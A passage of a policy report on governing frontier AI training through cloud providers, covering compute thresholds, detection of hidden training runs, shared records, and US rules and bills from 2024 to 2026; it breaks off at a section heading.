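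Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, to catch customers whose needs grow over time. In this example, the warnings would come on days 50 and 80. A provider that waited for the first warning would start its checks with half the training done, but it could start earlier because customers usually have to order this many chips in advance.

A developer could also divide the run among ten providers:

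| Arrangement | What each provider sees | Operations at each provider |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 29,000 chips for 100 days | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Ten providers at the same time | 2,900 chips for 100 days | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Ten providers in turn | 29,000 chips for 10 days | 10<sup>25</sup> |

If a customer divides the work equally among ten providers, whether in turn or at the same time, each provider sees only a tenth of the threshold, which triggers no warning. A customer that uses the providers in turn needs an enormous cluster at each one, so *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. This doesn't help when the ten providers share the work at the same time, because each sees a much smaller cluster.

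### Telling training from other work

Running a finished model doesn't count towards a training threshold, so a provider needs a way to check what customers say they are using their clusters for. In 2024, the best classifiers for similar tasks were right about 95 percent of the time. *Governing Through the Cloud*, published that year, warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

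Newer classifiers do better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 tests on nine types of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they recorded readings such as power, temperature and memory use from the chips' built-in sensors. Using 30 seconds of readings, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work.

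Suppose that providers run 1,000 large jobs in a year and 20 of them are frontier training runs. If the same error rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would flag nearly all of the 20 but also about 30 of the other 980, so about three in five reports would be wrong. A provider could reduce the errors by watching a job for weeks and asking the customer about anything odd before filing a report. But some innocent jobs may look like training the whole time, and watching them for longer would not clear them.

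Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the classifier to catch it. In the last round, they designed disguises knowing exactly how the previous classifier worked. The improved classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of these disguises when it had not seen the trick before, and all of them when it had. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training runs spread over several chips, though the largest machines in the study had eight chips.

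The sensors are useful only if nobody can tamper with the readings. A cloud customer usually can't, because the provider controls the underlying system. But some customers rent "bare-metal" machines, on which they run all the software themselves, and they might be able to send false readings, though the provider would still control the network.

Another way to prevent tampering is to measure the electricity from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of data, their classifier distinguished training, the running of finished models and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed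 brief updates to a small part of a model with long stretches of ordinary use. The classifier caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, rising to at least 98 percent when they added a rule for detecting the dip in power as the model updates. All the tests used a single chip.

An inspector could record a chip's supply current during a customer's declared work and raise an alarm whenever the current later differs, instead of teaching a classifier what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one chip and a small model. The monitor detected all 188 periods of hidden training in a day of testing and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each chip in a cluster of 2,900 had its own monitor with that error rate, there would be about 330 false alarms an hour, so a provider would have to combine the signals before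 acting on them. The method also failed without warning when the customer ran some training during the original recording, because the monitor then treated training as normal.

A single meter for a whole data centre would be simpler to install. Training makes power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for tracking this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise hid up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the method still detected at least 87 percent of such runs within a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for training, and at worst more than tripled it.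 However, the power data was all simulated, and other work with a regular rhythm can also cause false alarms.

So a provider can probably recognise a large, undisguised training run on its own machines, but none of these researchers tested a real cluster of thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and use may become harder to tell apart as they become more alike technically.

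### Splitting a run among providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that splitting a training run across providers to stay under the threshold would be very difficult. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above the compute used for today's models, the developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers to stay under it, and few companies have enough chips to be one of them.

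But a provider that rents out a tenth of the chips needs to host only 2,900 of them rather than 29,000, and many more providers can do that. Lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations would catch a run split evenly among ten providers, but the developer could stay below it by splitting the run evenly among eleven.

Shared records are a better remedy. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that every provider identify its customers and report large jobs to a central body, using code numbers instead of names. The central body can then add up each customer's jobs. Seferis and Fist do not expect this to make evasion impossible. They would count it as a success if evading detection stretched a training run that normally takes about 100 days to three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then.

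The argument assumes that fewer than ten providers can train frontier models, and that all of them take part. It also relies on good identity checks, since a developer with ten shell companies would otherwise appear under ten code numbers. These checks should be easier for a cloud provider than for a bank, because the provider has far fewer large customers to investigate.

Providers would also have to share records of jobs well below the threshold for a full investigation. If they shared every job above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a developer would have to split a 10<sup>26</sup> run into more than 100 pieces to stay out of the database. But about 290 chips can perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days, so the database would also include many ordinary companies and the smaller providers that serve them, and much of the saving that Egan and Heim expected from a narrow scheme would disappear.

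American competition law may also be an obstacle, because it limits what rival companies can tell each other. Egan and Heim note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said companies may share information about cyber threats, and they recommend similar guidance for compute. They also mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

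### Training at several sites

A developer may also spread a run over several data centres for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of electricity in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that OpenAI and Google had already done this for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. If one provider owns all the sites, it can add up the chips.

A training run split across different providers is harder to detect. Such runs used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, but newer methods cut this traffic by a factor of up to 500. The chips that trained INTELLECT-1, a model with about ten billion parameters (adjustable numbers), were on different continents and synchronised over the internet only once every 38 minutes. Providers could look for clusters that regularly exchange data, but Kryś and colleagues think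 this would be difficult unless the providers shared information, and a developer could make the exchanges less regular.

Egan had helped propose the customer-identification scheme two years earlier. She and her co-authors now wrote that work on identity checks and monitoring was advancing too slowly to deal with split runs. They still thought compute was worth regulating, because the new methods let developers use scattered chips but don't reduce the number of chips they need.

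Shared records could make the scheme work for runs spread over several clouds if they included where each cluster sends its data and how much. This would mean closer surveillance of customers' traffic. Neither shared records nor a lower threshold would detect a model trained by thousands of volunteers on their own computers, because no cloud provider is involved. In 2025 such models were small and performed worse than others of their size. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers who want to avoid regulation may arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring.

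### Falling compute needs

Suppose, for illustration, that better training methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take an eighth as many in three years, or about 3,600 of the same chips for 100 days. New models as capable as those the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold was meant to cover would then fall below it.

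Sharing records doesn't solve this, because the whole run is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold does, but that also brings in more developers, many of whom are doing nothing new. Inflation has only made the threshold for cash reports too low. A fixed compute threshold can also become too low, because as budgets grow it catches more models that are no longer unusual. At the same time, it can be too high to catch efficient models with dangerous abilities.

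Egan and Heim want regular reviews of the threshold, which could also raise it if society gets better at coping with a given level of ability. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that new abilities and their risks are likely to appear first in the models that use the most compute. A high threshold can therefore give early warning of new dangers, but it cannot stop known ones from spreading to models that use less compute.

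### Abilities gained after training

A model can also improve a great deal after its main training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* cites o1, an OpenAI model that received extra training in reasoning. o1 did much better than GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics questions, although the extra training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used for GPT-4o's main run. Using the same amount of compute for more of GPT-4o's original kind of training would have made almost no difference. A model's total training compute can therefore understate what it can do.

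Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the new model benefits from the stronger model's training without repeating it. The provider sees only the compute used to train the new model.

Shared records would help if they showed that two jobs worked on the same model, but a provider cannot see which model a customer is training and would have to rely on the customer's declaration. A lower threshold would catch some of the later training. For example, later training that took a tenth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would reach a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. But distillation and small improvements can take much less, and a threshold low enough to include them would also cover a lot of routine work. Testing the finished model would be a more direct way to find out what it can do, but only the developer, or someone the developer gives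 access to, can run the tests.

### Customer confidentiality

AI companies guard their plans closely, and a competitor may be able to infer from the number of chips a company is using that a new model is coming. Some cloud providers compete with these companies by building their own AI models. They can already see how many chips their own customers use, but a shared database could also show them how many chips other providers' customers use.

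*Governing Through the Cloud* answers that the scheme needs only information about quantities and patterns, not code or data. The scheme would mostly cover large companies, which privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect less strictly than individuals. Providers could also keep the detailed records themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

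Foreign customers may still worry about what the US government could demand. *Governing Through the Cloud* mentions that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. One proposal is for providers to report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which could share some of the information with the US. This might reassure foreign customers, but it would make American oversight slower and dependent on other governments.

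Shared records and lower thresholds both make the confidentiality problem worse, because they expose more customers' information to more people. Code numbers help only a little when there are so few frontier developers. If the database shows a customer with 29,000 chips, people in the industry may be able to guess who it is.

A broader scheme would also be harder on small providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges that new requirements could keep smaller companies out of the market and strengthen the hyperscalers. It suggests that government agencies support free, open-source tools for checking compute use. These tools would lower the cost of measurement, but a small provider would still need staff to investigate customers and decide what to report.

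## US rules and bills for cloud providers, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, a few months after Egan and Heim published their scheme, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule with several of the same elements. Since then, members of Congress have introduced a bill on voluntary reports, Commerce has put an export rule into effect, and Microsoft has asked for mandatory screening. As of December 2026, no federal law requires a cloud provider to tell the government that a customer is training a frontier model.

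### The 2024 proposal

On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. The identification requirement came from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. It was meant to help catch foreign hackers, who often rent servers in the United States, attack American targets from them and close the account before investigators can find out who opened it. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, added the reporting requirement.

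The proposal would have required every American provider of rented computing power to have a written programme for identifying its foreign customers and their owners. The provider would have recorded each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and certified its programme to Commerce every year. The proposal set no minimum size, so a student abroad renting one small server would have faced the same checks as a company renting thousands of chips. Providers would also have had to ask their American customers where they were from, because they can't otherwise tell which customers are foreign.

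Customers can easily avoid such checks by renting from resellers, which buy computing power from a provider and rent it out again. The proposal would therefore have required American providers to make sure that each of their foreign resellers ran its own identification programme, to give Commerce a copy of the programme on request, and to stop supplying resellers that did not comply.

A separate duty to report on AI would have applied when a provider knew, or had reason to know, of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws or choosing targets. The provider would have had 15 days to report the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run, and the type of chip.

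A provider can't tell from its records what a model can do, so Commerce was supposed to publish technical conditions to serve as a proxy for dangerous abilities. Until it did, Biden's order treated a model as having them if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a cluster in a single data centre, with fast connections and a theoretical top speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

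The requirement for a single fast cluster left a large gap. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that some developers use for training, so a cluster would have needed about 50,000 of them to qualify. A developer with 29,000 H100s could have passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 100 days without meeting the definition. A developer that divided a larger cluster between two sites could also have passed that total without meeting it.

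### Objections to the proposal and its present status

Cloud companies, trade associations and individual users raised objections in public comments, many of them about cost. Someone can open a cloud account in minutes with a payment card and an email address, while tracing the owners of a foreign company takes trained staff. Commenters also worried about privacy, because providers would have to store identity data they had no other use for, and European data protection law limits how much personal information a company may collect.

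Others warned that foreign customers would leave US providers. A company in Brazil, for example, could rent from a European or Chinese provider to avoid giving its ownership records to an American firm. Hackers with stolen identities might still pass the checks.

These objections are much stronger against the identification duty than against the training reports. A hacker needs only one cheap server, so a rule aimed at hackers has to cover a huge number of small accounts. The training reports would cover very few customers, because few would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Commerce would have let a provider with a good programme for detecting abuse seek an exemption from the identification duty.

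Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. Trump's own 2021 order survived, so Commerce could still have finished the identification rule. It has not, so the 2024 proposal is not binding. A draft bill of January 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have ordered the department to write such regulations within 180 days, which would have made little sense if they already existed.

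The revocation also ended a parallel effort to get information directly from developers. In September 2024 BIS had proposed that American companies report every quarter on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and on the large clusters they owned. Together the two proposals would have covered American developers through their own reports and foreign developers through their cloud providers.

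### The Cloud Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote the January 2026 draft. It would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers. If a customer had links to a "specified foreign entity", the provider would also have had to inform the intelligence agencies and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The term comes from the tax code and covers, among others, companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

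The draft's title referred to training AI models, but its duty to identify customers had no compute threshold. Commerce could have barred a customer only for malicious cyber activity, not for training a powerful model.

In June 2026 Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced a much milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers linked to US adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

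A cloud provider may need legal permission to volunteer information about its customers to the government. The bill's official record, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), lists sections 2702 and 2711 of the federal criminal code among the provisions the bill concerns. Both sections are part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Section 2702 bars a company that offers storage or processing to the public over a network from giving the government its customers' files or account records unless an exception applies.

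The existing exceptions cover situations such as customer consent, an emergency that threatens someone's life, and disclosures needed to protect the provider's own property. None clearly fits a provider that suspects a customer in Singapore of training a model for a company in Shenzhen. If the provider reports the customer and is wrong about the law, the customer may sue. The bill would add exceptions for both content and records. Without them, cloud providers remain in nearly the opposite position to banks, which must report suspicions and cannot be sued by their customers for doing so.

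Providers do need permission, but perhaps less than the sponsors suggest. A provider could ask for consent in its contract, and a customer that wanted 1,000 scarce chips might well agree. It is less certain that a clause deep in the standard terms of service counts as consent, and a provider's lawyers may not want to test that in court.

Statements about the bill have been confusing. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar said it would "require" cloud companies to verify their users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also described mandatory customer checks. Those descriptions match the January draft, but the official title of the June bill refers only to "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government".

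Reporting would be voluntary under the June bill, so providers would have no reason to file reports just to protect themselves. They would also have little reason to look for misuse by customers that pay well. Most reports would probably come from companies that already watch their customers closely.

The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 30 June 2026. Like the telecom security bill, it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

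### The export rule of November 2026

Only one of the four measures is in force, an export control from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS published it as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, while the public could still comment.

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent advanced chips to a company in Beijing even where shipping the same chips to Beijing would have required a US licence.

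In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access directly, according to the trade-law post *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The November rule relies instead on BIS's existing power to control where chips go and what people use them for, and makes certain kinds of rental a restricted use of the chip. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old position but doesn't entirely overturn it.

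Under the restriction, a company that wants to export controlled AI chips, ship them between foreign countries, or transfer them within a foreign country must ask who will use them. It needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives customers headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, access to more than 12,000,000 units of processing performance. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

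The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, though BIS issued it.

The rule also requires companies to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Businesses with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that it had never enforced. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) described the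 overall effect as much greater scrutiny of chip sales to outside data centres abroad.

### What 12,000,000 units means

The unit is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS adopted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For a single chip,

TPP = top speed in trillions of operations a second × length of each number in bits

Chips usually work faster with shorter numbers, so a measure of speed alone would depend on which kind of arithmetic the manufacturer chose to advertise. Multiplying by the length largely removes the difference. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

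989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

With 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. To find how many H100s reach the threshold, divide:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

A newer Nvidia chip, the B200, scores about 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough.

This threshold is low compared with those for frontier training. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days and would take more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H100, all 760 would cost about $13 million a year. Many companies that have never trained a frontier model spend that much on computing.

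BIS says the level it chose can support training or running advanced models, and running them takes fewer chips than training them. A few hundred chips can also train a finished model further or run one copied from elsewhere. Those uses also matter to a government trying to limit what Chinese companies can do with AI.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures the capacity a customer can use, whereas a training threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations measures the work done. An operator knows from the contract how many chips it is providing, so it can apply the rule before the customer runs anything, without estimating total operations or distinguishing training from other work. But 800 chips count the same whether the customer uses them to train a model that finds software flaws or to predict the weather.

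The licence requirement has one exception based on use, for commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. A data centre that relies on this exception has to know that its customer is running such a system, and the classifiers that recognise different kinds of work might help with that.

### Linked data centres

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres" so that a customer cannot stay under the limit by splitting rentals among them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator gives a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is about 12.7 million units, and the licence requirement applies.

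Rentals split between two unconnected operators are harder to catch. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each would have about 22 million units in all, but neither operator would pass the threshold. BIS has not created a shared record that would let anyone add the two rentals together. Training one large model across both operators would be awkward, but the company could easily use them for separate jobs.

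Morrison Foerster recommends that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also advises companies to send BIS comments on the threshold and the method of adding up capacity.

### The knowledge standard and the February deadline

Under export law, "knowledge" covers both certainty and an awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Suppose a six-month-old company in Thailand, with no products and a sole director who lives in Shanghai, asks to rent 2,000 chips. An operator that signs the contract without asking who owns the company might later have trouble arguing that it did not know.

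This standard gives operators a reason to investigate their customers, and BIS says that data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control. The rule therefore imposes something close to a know-your-customer duty, but it is less prescriptive than the 2024 proposal, which listed the details to collect and required annual certification.

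The rule doesn't require a data centre to report its customers or their training runs. A company tells BIS about a customer when it applies for a licence, so the government hears mainly from companies that have decided they need one. An operator reports nothing if it wrongly concludes that its customer is not Chinese, or if it serves only American or European developers. The reports required for shipments to American companies in the five diversion-risk countries cover the export of chips, not how the chips are used.

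In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing, case by case, applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to customers in China. The licence conditions include know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The US government may therefore approve the sale of some advanced chips to a Chinese company but require a separate licence before a data centre elsewhere can rent similar chips to that company.

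The November rule still applies after chips have arrived. If a data centre in Indonesia first serves local banks and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the change of use requires a licence, even if the current owner took no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to covered customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The deadline is 17 February 2027, so a slow decision by BIS could be as damaging as a refusal. Comments are due on 19 January, which leaves BIS only four weeks to change anything before the deadline. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of past rentals "contestable", so companies that thought their past services were lawful may dispute those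 assertions.

The rule has a large domestic gap. It applies to chips that someone exports or moves abroad, and BIS describes the relevant data centres as overseas. An American provider that installs chips in Virginia does not export them, so a Chinese company that rents those chips over the internet appears to fall outside the rule. The Cloud Security Act concerns this kind of customer.

### Microsoft's call for mandatory reports

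On 8 December 2026 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, urged the government to make the large American cloud providers screen customers who develop AI on their machines and report potentially questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Smith had made a similar proposal in 2023, called KY3C, short for "know your cloud, your customers and your content".

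The request was part of a larger package. Sina's *Microsoft Urges Congress to Pass Comprehensive AI Safety Legislation* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Smith proposed five measures on Microsoft's website, including legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous AI capabilities. He wanted both parties in Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 because AI was advancing faster than society's ability to protect the public, according to Eastmoney's report of the same statement (2026, in Chinese). ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026) also reports his warning that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves.

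Smith argued that customer checks would be particularly useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers cannot withdraw them or see how people use them. But someone modifying a large model, or running it for thousands of users, usually has to rent chips, and the provider can at least find out who that person is. Checks would do little about smaller models that people run on their own computers.

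According to news reports, the proposal would create a suspicion report, so its effect would depend heavily on what counts as questionable. If the term means a hidden Chinese owner, a provider can check company registers and payment records. If it means that a customer is building a dangerous model, the provider has much less evidence to examine.

Microsoft has commercial reasons to prefer a law to screening customers voluntarily. A provider that screens customers when its competitors don't may lose business to them, while a law would bind Microsoft's large American competitors too. A duty to report would presumably also come with protection from lawsuits under the Stored Communications Act. And open-weight models bring business to cloud providers, as The News International notes, so Microsoft gains if customer checks make lawmakers more comfortable with these models. Microsoft's support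 is therefore weak evidence that the proposal's benefits would exceed its costs, though these commercial interests don't make the proposal wrong.

Smith's statement is not binding. Congress would have to decide which providers and customers to cover, who would receive the reports, and what would happen to providers that failed to file.

### Foreign rivals and AI safety

| Measure | What providers do | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
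|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Identify foreign customers, supervise foreign resellers and report certain training runs | A foreign customer; for reports, a large model that could aid cyberattacks | Never completed; Trump revoked the order behind the training reports |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | May report to Commerce | Suspected misuse by a customer linked to a US adversary | In a House committee |
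| BIS rule, November 2026 | Investigate customers and obtain a licence | More than 12,000,000 TPP for companies from listed countries, using chips abroad | In force |
| Microsoft's call, December 2026 | Screen AI developers and report them | Questionable behaviour, not yet defined | A request to Congress |

The Cloud Security Act and the BIS rule target foreign rivals. Both depend mainly on who the customer is, and a company from a listed country can come under the BIS rule without doing anything dangerous. The 2024 proposal also covered only foreign customers, but its training reports would have given the government some information about the model too. Microsoft's call comes closest to safety oversight because it is part of a package on dangerous AI, though news reports also describe the screening as a way to limit US rivals.

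Export controls and safety oversight can treat the same customers in opposite ways. For example, a company in California might rent 50,000 chips to train the most capable model in the world, while a Chinese company rents 800 chips in Malaysia to translate product descriptions. The BIS rule would require the Malaysian data centre to get a licence but would require nothing of the Californian company's provider, even though a safety regulator would want to hear about the Californian model first.

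The two aims also call for different responses. An export official who finds a forbidden customer wants the provider to cut it off, while a safety official may prefer to keep the customer so that someone can see how large its training runs are and ask what tests it has done.

California came close to enacting a cloud law aimed at safety. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made operators of computing clusters identify any customer, American or foreign, that rented enough computing power to train a very large model. Operators would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train one, keep records for the state's attorney general and be able to shut down the customer's rented computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, places safety duties on AI developers and omits the requirements for cloud providers.

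## How far the bank and telecom evidence applies to AI clouds

Cloud providers would have far fewer frontier training runs to report than banks have suspicious transactions, so with a high threshold the government should not receive the huge number of reports that FinCEN does. Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem in the cloud than in banking, because a few companies own most of the world's AI chips, and several of them also invest in AI developers, compete with them or run an AI lab themselves.

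### How many reports there would be

By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, had identified 33 models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Only two had estimates above 10<sup>26</sup>: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection ranges from about 10 models if investment falls short of expectations to about 80 if many companies can afford such training runs.

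An increase from 30 models to 200 in three years is roughly 60 new models a year. If each training run led to ten reports, from the first notice to the last update, officials would receive about 600 a year, or two or three every working day. By comparison, FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025. Even a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would produce a manageable number of reports, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028.

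These forecasts leave out models that developers never announce, and Epoch counts several versions built on the same training run as one model. Even if the true number were several times higher, a small office could still read every report. The more serious risk is that the reports would miss important models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-5 broke the pattern of each GPT model using about 100 times as much compute as the one before. If developers keep finding ways to improve models without larger training runs, some of the most capable models may never reach the threshold.

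A badly worded trigger could still produce a lot of useless reports. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and about half of its compute that year went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the speed assumed in the earlier example, half of those chips perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over three days:

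10<sup>26</sup> / (870,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 287,000 seconds

If providers had to report every time a customer's total compute use rose by 10<sup>26</sup> operations, they would file about 110 reports a year on OpenAI alone, most of them about experiments. The trigger therefore has to be a single training run, and the provider will usually need the customer to say which jobs belong to that run.

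A duty to report suspected misuse would cover many more customers. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Suppose a university in Jordan suddenly rents 500 chips. It might be training an Arabic language model, or it might be a front for a company under sanctions. The provider can't read the university's code, and in Takáts's model, fines are least effective at producing useful reports when the signals are this weak. A provider that feared a large penalty would probably report the university just in case.

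Chip sellers may already be de-risking. The November 2026 export rule requires a licence only when a data centre gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. But within ten days of the announcement, distributors were telling neoclouds that they would supply no Nvidia chips if any capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarised in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

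### Partners, rivals and parent companies

Virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The other leading American labs use chips that belong to their parent companies:

| Developer | Chips in use at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
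| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google, joined in 2026 by SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The figures are Epoch AI's central estimates, and some are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. On the central estimates, the three labs with parent companies account for 52 percent of the total, so a duty that applied only to rented chips would miss about half of the compute at the five labs.

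Providers that rent to frontier developers often gain financially when those developers succeed. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Amazon and Google own minority stakes in Anthropic. Cloud companies also sell access to Anthropic's models, and their share of the revenue was reportedly $360 million in 2025.

Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, TD Bank's $3.1 billion penalty is less than Anthropic spends in a month. Several suppliers share this money and only part of it is profit, but a provider would still lose a lot by driving such a customer away.

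This conflict matters less for threshold reports. TD Bank could leave payments out of its monitoring software for years without anyone outside noticing, but a provider can't plausibly overlook a customer that occupies 29,000 of its chips. Outsiders can also track large data centres, as Epoch AI does using satellite images and permits. Amazon built one of the centres it tracks, in Indiana, for Anthropic, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. The conflict matters much more when a provider has to judge whether a customer's behaviour is questionable, as it would under Microsoft's December 2026 proposal.

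Some providers would be reporting on rivals. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its own lab competes with Anthropic, and SpaceX rents chips to both companies. A provider in this position might be tempted to file a suspicion report to delay a competitor's launch. If Congress copied the bank rules, the competitor could not see the report or sue over it.

Threshold reports don't need that secrecy, because a developer already knows that it is training a model. The provider could give the developer a copy so that the developer could correct any mistakes. Nobody outside the carriers and the government could do that with the NSA's phone records. The provider could also keep the staff who file reports separate from those who build or sell competing models.

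When Google trains a model on its own chips, a report from its cloud division is Google reporting on itself, and the government has no second account to check it against. Chip suppliers could provide part of that second account, because their sales records show how much hardware a company has bought. Broadcom, for example, helps make Google's AI chips and shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. But a supplier doesn't know what its customer does with the chips.

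### What an intruder could learn

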